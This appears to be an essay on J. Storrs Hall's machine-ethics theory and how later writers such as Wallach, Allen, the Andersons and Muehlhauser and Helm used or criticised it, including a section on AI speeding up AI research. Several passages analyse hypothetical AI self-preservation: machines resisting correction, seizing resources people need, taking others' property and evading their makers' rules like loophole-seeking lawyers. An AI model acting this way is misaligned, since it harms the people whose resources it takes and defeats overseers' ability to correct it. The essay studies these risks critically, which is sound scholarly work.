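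Self-protection and the pursuit of resources are invariants by Hall's definition. A machine can achieve very little once it is switched off, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power. So a machine would have reason to keep both traits through every redesign, and either could lead it to hurt people even if it disliked no one. It might resist attempts to correct it, or take resources that people need to live. This is a serious objection to Hall's method, because the survival of a trait shows only that the trait is useful to the machine.

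In *Beyond AI*, Hall argues that any goal implies a kind of self-interest. If two agents with different goals can both use some resource, each would rather have it for itself. He says this could happen even if both had instructions to seek the good of humanity, since their specific goals might be very different.

His best answer is that self-interest also makes a machine governable. It gives the community "both a carrot and a stick", whereas a creature that does not care what happens to it is hard to punish. If other machines can detect cheating and retaliate, a far-sighted machine that wants to survive and gain resources will prefer honest trade. On this view, Omohundro's drives make the moral ladder work in a community, though they are dangerous in a machine with no equals.

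Hall argues that such a community would include people because of the economic law of comparative advantage, which he explains with an example. In an hour you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys, and your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and he makes eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all eight. Compared with making the goods yourselves, the trade saves you half an hour and Joe four hours, even though you are better than he is at both jobs. Hall concludes that even much more productive AIs would gain by trading with people.

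The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his workshop. Hall expects AIs to reproduce by copying the program, and a copy of you in Joe's workshop could make 32 doohickeys in a day instead of Joe's eight. Joe is protected because he, or someone on his side, can deter the theft, so the argument from trade also depends on a balance of power.

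Hall concedes that AIs' abilities could differ much more than people's do, and that an early lead might help some of them acquire resources, which "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism". He does not solve this problem. He is optimistic mainly because he thinks no machine will get very far ahead quickly.

Hall was still writing about the question in 2011, when his chapter "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines" appeared in the Andersons' anthology (pp. 512–523). *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* cites the chapter's last two pages, among other works, for the view that intelligent machines with the right values could solve many of humanity's problems. Hall had been even more hopeful in the lecture, where he predicted that in 50 years AIs would be essentially the only really moral creatures and people would be learning morals from them.

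### How far AI now helps to build its successors

In *Beyond AI* Hall rejects the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it becomes dominant almost overnight. He thought that only about ten supercomputers in the world could run a human-level mind, and that the software would take years to write and would be slow and buggy at first. He expected a decade to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and machines significantly more capable than people. Nobody would control the process during that time. The decade matters to his argument because it would give many machines of similar strength time to form a community.

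He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not computer science researchers or even programmers". This was wrong, as AI agents now do a large amount of programming and research at the companies that develop them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, though they fail at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models.

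Hall thought progress would speed up noticeably only when the total effort of AIs began to rival that of human AI researchers. Progress has already sped up at Anthropic, another leading developer, according to an 11-week investigation by the independent evaluator METR, which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

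The 80% figure is in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that once this is counted separately, AI still contributes to the acceleration but accounts for less than half of it. A doubled pace makes Hall's decade harder to rely on, though it is far from an overnight takeoff.

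People still choose what goes into the next generation of machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that humans set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Hall expected machines to come under strong pressure towards self-interest once they took part in those choices. Until then, engineers have more freedom to decide which traits their machines start with.

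## How did the founders of the field cite and use Hall's work?

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2008) set out to guide the engineering of artificial moral agents, but they had much less capable machines in mind than Hall did. In the book's introduction, they predicted that within a few years a computer system acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe, and they imagined one in July 2012. A bank's software calculates that it can profit by advising a quarter of its customers to buy oil futures and then selling short to the rest. The price of oil jumps, so the software that runs New Jersey's power grid relies on coal-fired plants to keep costs down. One of them explodes, and half the East Coast loses power. Airport security software treats the blackout as a possible terrorist attack, and robotic machine guns on the Mexican border go on red alert. Hundreds of people die,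 although none of the programs is nearly as intelligent as a person.

To prevent such accidents, Wallach and Allen wanted machines to have "functional morality", the ability to assess a moral problem and respond to it. They contrasted this with "operational morality", in which designers and users make all the moral decisions. They expected engineers to build machines with some functional morality soon, whether or not anyone ever built a conscious machine.

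The last of the book's twelve chapters has a section on Hall's main subject, machines that equal or surpass people. In a talk about the book, Wallach (2010) said this section covers the singularity (the supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence) and how to keep such machines friendly to people. The rest of the chapter covers legal responsibility, rights for robots and public policy. Wallach read out a complaint that work on moral faculties for machines was "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the large amount of writing about speculative futures.

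A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor thought *Moral Machines* (2009) had its priorities wrong and called it "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI." The reviewer picked out an argument the book mentions, that AIs would value people for the diversity of their ideas. That argument doesn't explain what would stop an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse. Hall's argument from trade has a similar weakness, because it also makes people's safety depend on their usefulness.

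### How close was Hall to "Moral Machines"?

The book's introduction does not name Hall or any other machine ethics researcher. The passages Wallach read from the last chapter name Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec as the enthusiasts for superhuman machines. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book has a full bibliography but minimal endnotes, so a bibliography entry for Hall would not show how the authors used his work.

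Some of the book's ideas are close to Hall's. Wallach said in his talk that one bottom-up approach starts from the idea that evolution may have given people a "moral grammar", and he asked whether engineers could reproduce that evolution in machines. Hall had also compared the conscience to grammar and attributed it to evolution, though he wanted engineers to copy the result rather than repeat the process. This is weak evidence of influence, because Hall had called the comparison fairly common, and by 2007 the legal scholar John Mikhail was publishing on "universal moral grammar".

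The last chapter also takes up punishment, which Hall had discussed in *Beyond AI*. Wallach and Allen pointed out that taking away an agent's freedom punishes it only if it values freedom. Hall had made a similar observation and concluded that self-interest makes a machine easier to govern. Wallach and Allen instead thought engineers could build successful artificial moral agents without holding them responsible for anything, just as chess programs win tournaments without getting the credit.

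The evidence of personal contact is better. In the Foresight Institute post *Machine Ethics / Moral Machines postscript*, Hall linked to a recording of "Ethics for Machines", a talk he had given a couple of years earlier, and said that Wallach can be seen asking a question at about minute 27. The talk was probably the December 2006 lecture in Florida, which has the same title and took place at a colloquium where Wallach also spoke. If so, Wallach heard Hall's argument about invariants almost two years before *Moral Machines* came out. Hall does not say in the post what Wallach asked.

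Wallach had called Hall a "key player" at that colloquium, but he did not include him in a 2009 special issue of *Philosophy Now* on machine morality. Wallach's editorial, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, introduced articles by Torrance, Moor, the philosopher Tom Powers and the Andersons, and did not mention Hall. Its title is almost the same as the subtitle of Hall's *Beyond AI*, "Creating the Conscience of the Machine", though Wallach may well have thought of the phrase himself. He wrote that futurology offered illuminating thought experiments, but that for the foreseeable future the field would mainly be about making autonomous systems safe.

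Allen was blunter two years later in *The Future of Moral Machines*, where he described himself as sceptical about the singularity and distanced himself from "techno-optimists" who believed that superhuman machines would be essentially friendly. Hall shared that optimism but did not expect a sudden jump.

### Two chapters in the Andersons' anthology

The Andersons wrote more about Hall, but not at first. In 2007 they discussed the fear that a machine might start out behaving ethically and later turn to serving itself, a problem close to the one in Hall's lecture the year before. They replied that people may have evolved a tendency to behave badly, which machines need not share. They credited this idea to the philosopher Eric Dietrich and did not mention Hall.

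Four years later, Anderson and Anderson's anthology included two chapters by Hall. "Ethics for Machines" is the third chapter, after Moor's on the nature of machine ethics and Susan Leigh Anderson's "Machine Metaethics". Anderson and Anderson present the three authors together as giving an overview of the new field.

The editors begin their account of the essay with Hall's forecast that computers will become cheaper, more common and eventually able to do anything a person can. They quote his advice that "it will behoove us to have taught them well their responsibilities toward us", whether or not the machines are conscious. This passage fits a book about safeguards for autonomous machines, but it makes Hall sound more like the other contributors than he was. He wanted machines to treat people well, but he also thought they needed an ethics that was valuable to them.

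Next the editors use the comparison with grammar to explain why the moral codes of different cultures have so much in common, such as putting moral rules above self-interest and common sense. They conclude that people have flourished as social animals by accepting what is best for the group, even when it is not best for them as individuals. Hall's theory of ethical evolution is harsher, since nobody has to know what is best for the group, and groups with better rules may conquer the others.

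Still, this part of the essay probably explains its place in the book. Moor classifies ethical machines, and Anderson asks which ethical theory to give them. Hall tries to explain why any creature has a morality at all, which is reasonable to include in the book's opening part on the nature of the field.

His newer chapter, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", is one of four visions of the future in the last part. In *Introduction*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) start with Helen Seville and Debora Field, who proposed an "Ethical Decision Assistant" on the web. It would show people the consequences of acting and of failing to act, let them experience those consequences in virtual reality, and stress consistency. Seville and Field wanted personal values to keep a role in private dilemmas, but they thought a machine could in principle make better decisions than people about social policy because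 it would be more consistent and impartial.

Susan Leigh Anderson's chapter comes directly after Hall's, and its title includes the hope that machines might "Inspire Us to Behave Better". Dietrich wrote the remaining chapter. Hall's prediction that people would one day learn morals from machines was therefore less unusual among these chapters than it might seem. Hall has no chapter in the long fourth part, where other contributors discuss how to build ethical machines and describe some they had begun to build.

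### Hall and Susan Leigh Anderson

In "Machine Metaethics", Anderson has a different idea of where a machine should get its ethics. She rejects theories with a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, and prefers the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. In medicine, for example, respect for a patient's autonomy outweighs the duty to do good if the patient is competent, but not otherwise. Ross gave no rule for settling such conflicts, but Anderson thought one could be learned by generalising from cases where people's intuitions are clear, and MedEthEx was an attempt to do this.

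When *Moral Machines* came out, she and Michael Anderson defended their method in detail in a November 2008 post on Wallach and Allen's blog. They complained that the book had confused the duties with the principle that decides between them. They also objected that MedEthEx used Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles for medical ethics, not Ross's duties. Neither the Andersons nor Wallach and Allen seem to have examined Hall's theory this closely.

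Anderson and Hall both wanted the machine itself to have an ethics, and both thought it might behave better than people do. Anderson reasoned that people act inconsistently when their emotions carry them away, whereas a machine can follow its principles rigorously. Hall also expected machines to benefit from having no violent emotions.

Anderson and Hall both reject relativism, for different reasons. Anderson points out that ethicists agree about many cases. In Hall's theory, such agreement is poor evidence that they are right, because people absorb a moral code from their culture and come to feel that its rules are universal. Ethicists who share a culture would therefore agree about many things whether or not they were right. The Andersons had a practical answer in their blog post: without agreement on at least some cases, there would be no ethics for a machine to learn. Hall had his own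 reason to trust people's moral intuitions, since he thought inherited codes were wiser than most attempts to improve them. Anderson and Hall could therefore start a machine off with much the same rules while disagreeing about what made the rules good.

Hall and Anderson would find it harder to agree on what counts as success. Anderson requires a machine to justify its behaviour with a principle that people can understand and accept. Hall models a conscience on grammar, and most native speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state. A machine with such a conscience might behave very well and still fail Anderson's test. Her requirement helps when something goes wrong, because people can inspect and correct a stated principle more easily than a habit.

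Anderson is also much more cautious about what machines should be allowed to do. She has limited domains in mind, such as medicine, so the machine's ethical theory does not have to cover every dilemma. She would not let a machine act alone in areas where people disagree about the right behaviour. She would begin with an adviser to human decision-makers, partly because an adviser does not need to know whether it has moral standing. A machine that acts on its own principles does, because it must decide whether to count its own interests. The answer can matter a great deal, since counting the robot servants in Hall's calculation reversed his verdict on which society was better.

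The Andersons' programs followed the order she recommends. MedEthEx gave advice, and a later program, EthEl, used the same rule to decide for itself when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal. This approach suited the machines of the time but would be difficult to apply to Hall's self-improving machines, which would not stay within the domain their designers had prepared them for.

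### Who took up his arguments later?

By the early 2010s, research on moral decisions by machines had split into two communities, one studying present-day systems and the other studying the risks from machines far more capable than people. Hall had written about those risks in the first community's anthology, and several writers on AI risk went on to cite him.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) criticise Hall directly in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They quote his statement in *Beyond AI* that criminality is "strongly and negatively correlated with IQ", which he used to support the idea that machines could be more moral than people. They reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the minds and societies that might explain why clever people commit fewer crimes. They define an intelligent machine as one that is good at achieving its goals in many environments.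 If its goal is to make paperclips, more intelligence will help it make more of them, but will not make it honest or lead it to decide that it has made enough. They suggest that people expect otherwise because they like intelligence and so assume that it comes with other good qualities.

Muehlhauser and Helm are right about this piece of evidence, but Hall had a better argument. He expected machines to behave well because many of them, of similar strength, would watch and punish each other. Muehlhauser and Helm consider only a single AI, for simplicity, and remark that competition among several could be even less predictable. They don't discuss the moral ladder. Apart from the remark about crime, they cite Hall only in a note on self-improving AI, which lists two of his works.

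Yet they make an argument close to one Hall made in 2000. They argue that a very capable machine would get around any rules its makers added to its goals, and they compare such a machine to a lawyer exploiting loopholes. Hall had made the point about corporations and tax law, but they cite Omohundro for it.

They also consider building concern for people into a machine's goals from the start, a possibility Hall's essay had left open. They object that nobody knows how to specify that concern precisely enough. A machine told to minimise human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, and one told to satisfy human desires might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

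Muehlhauser and Helm think it more promising to aim a machine at the values people would have if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. This is relevant to the problem in Hall's lecture that a machine can test its world model but not its utility function. What people would want under those conditions is partly a question about the world, so a machine with this goal would have some room for moral growth, because it could improve its idea of the good as it learned more about people. Muehlhauser and Helm do not connect this idea to Hall, and they leave open whose values the machine should use and how it could work them out.

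Their chapter appeared in a 2012 collection on the singularity that Moor co-edited. An early contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, includes a response by Allen and Wallach to a chapter by Omohundro, and one by Allen to Yudkowsky on friendly AI. So Allen and Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines*, did take part in the debate about superhuman machines, but they were responding to other people's versions of it.

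Other writers only list Hall. The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* includes three of his works from 2007, among them "Ethics for Artificial Intellects", his chapter in *Nanoethics*. *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, mentions him once, in a string of four references. It argues that machines should aim to satisfy preferences, because only the consequences of their actions matter to the people affected, as with a thunderstorm. Hall had warned that people do worse when they give up inherited rules and pursue good results directly. An obvious question for the essay is whether the same is true of machines, but it cites Hall only for his optimism.
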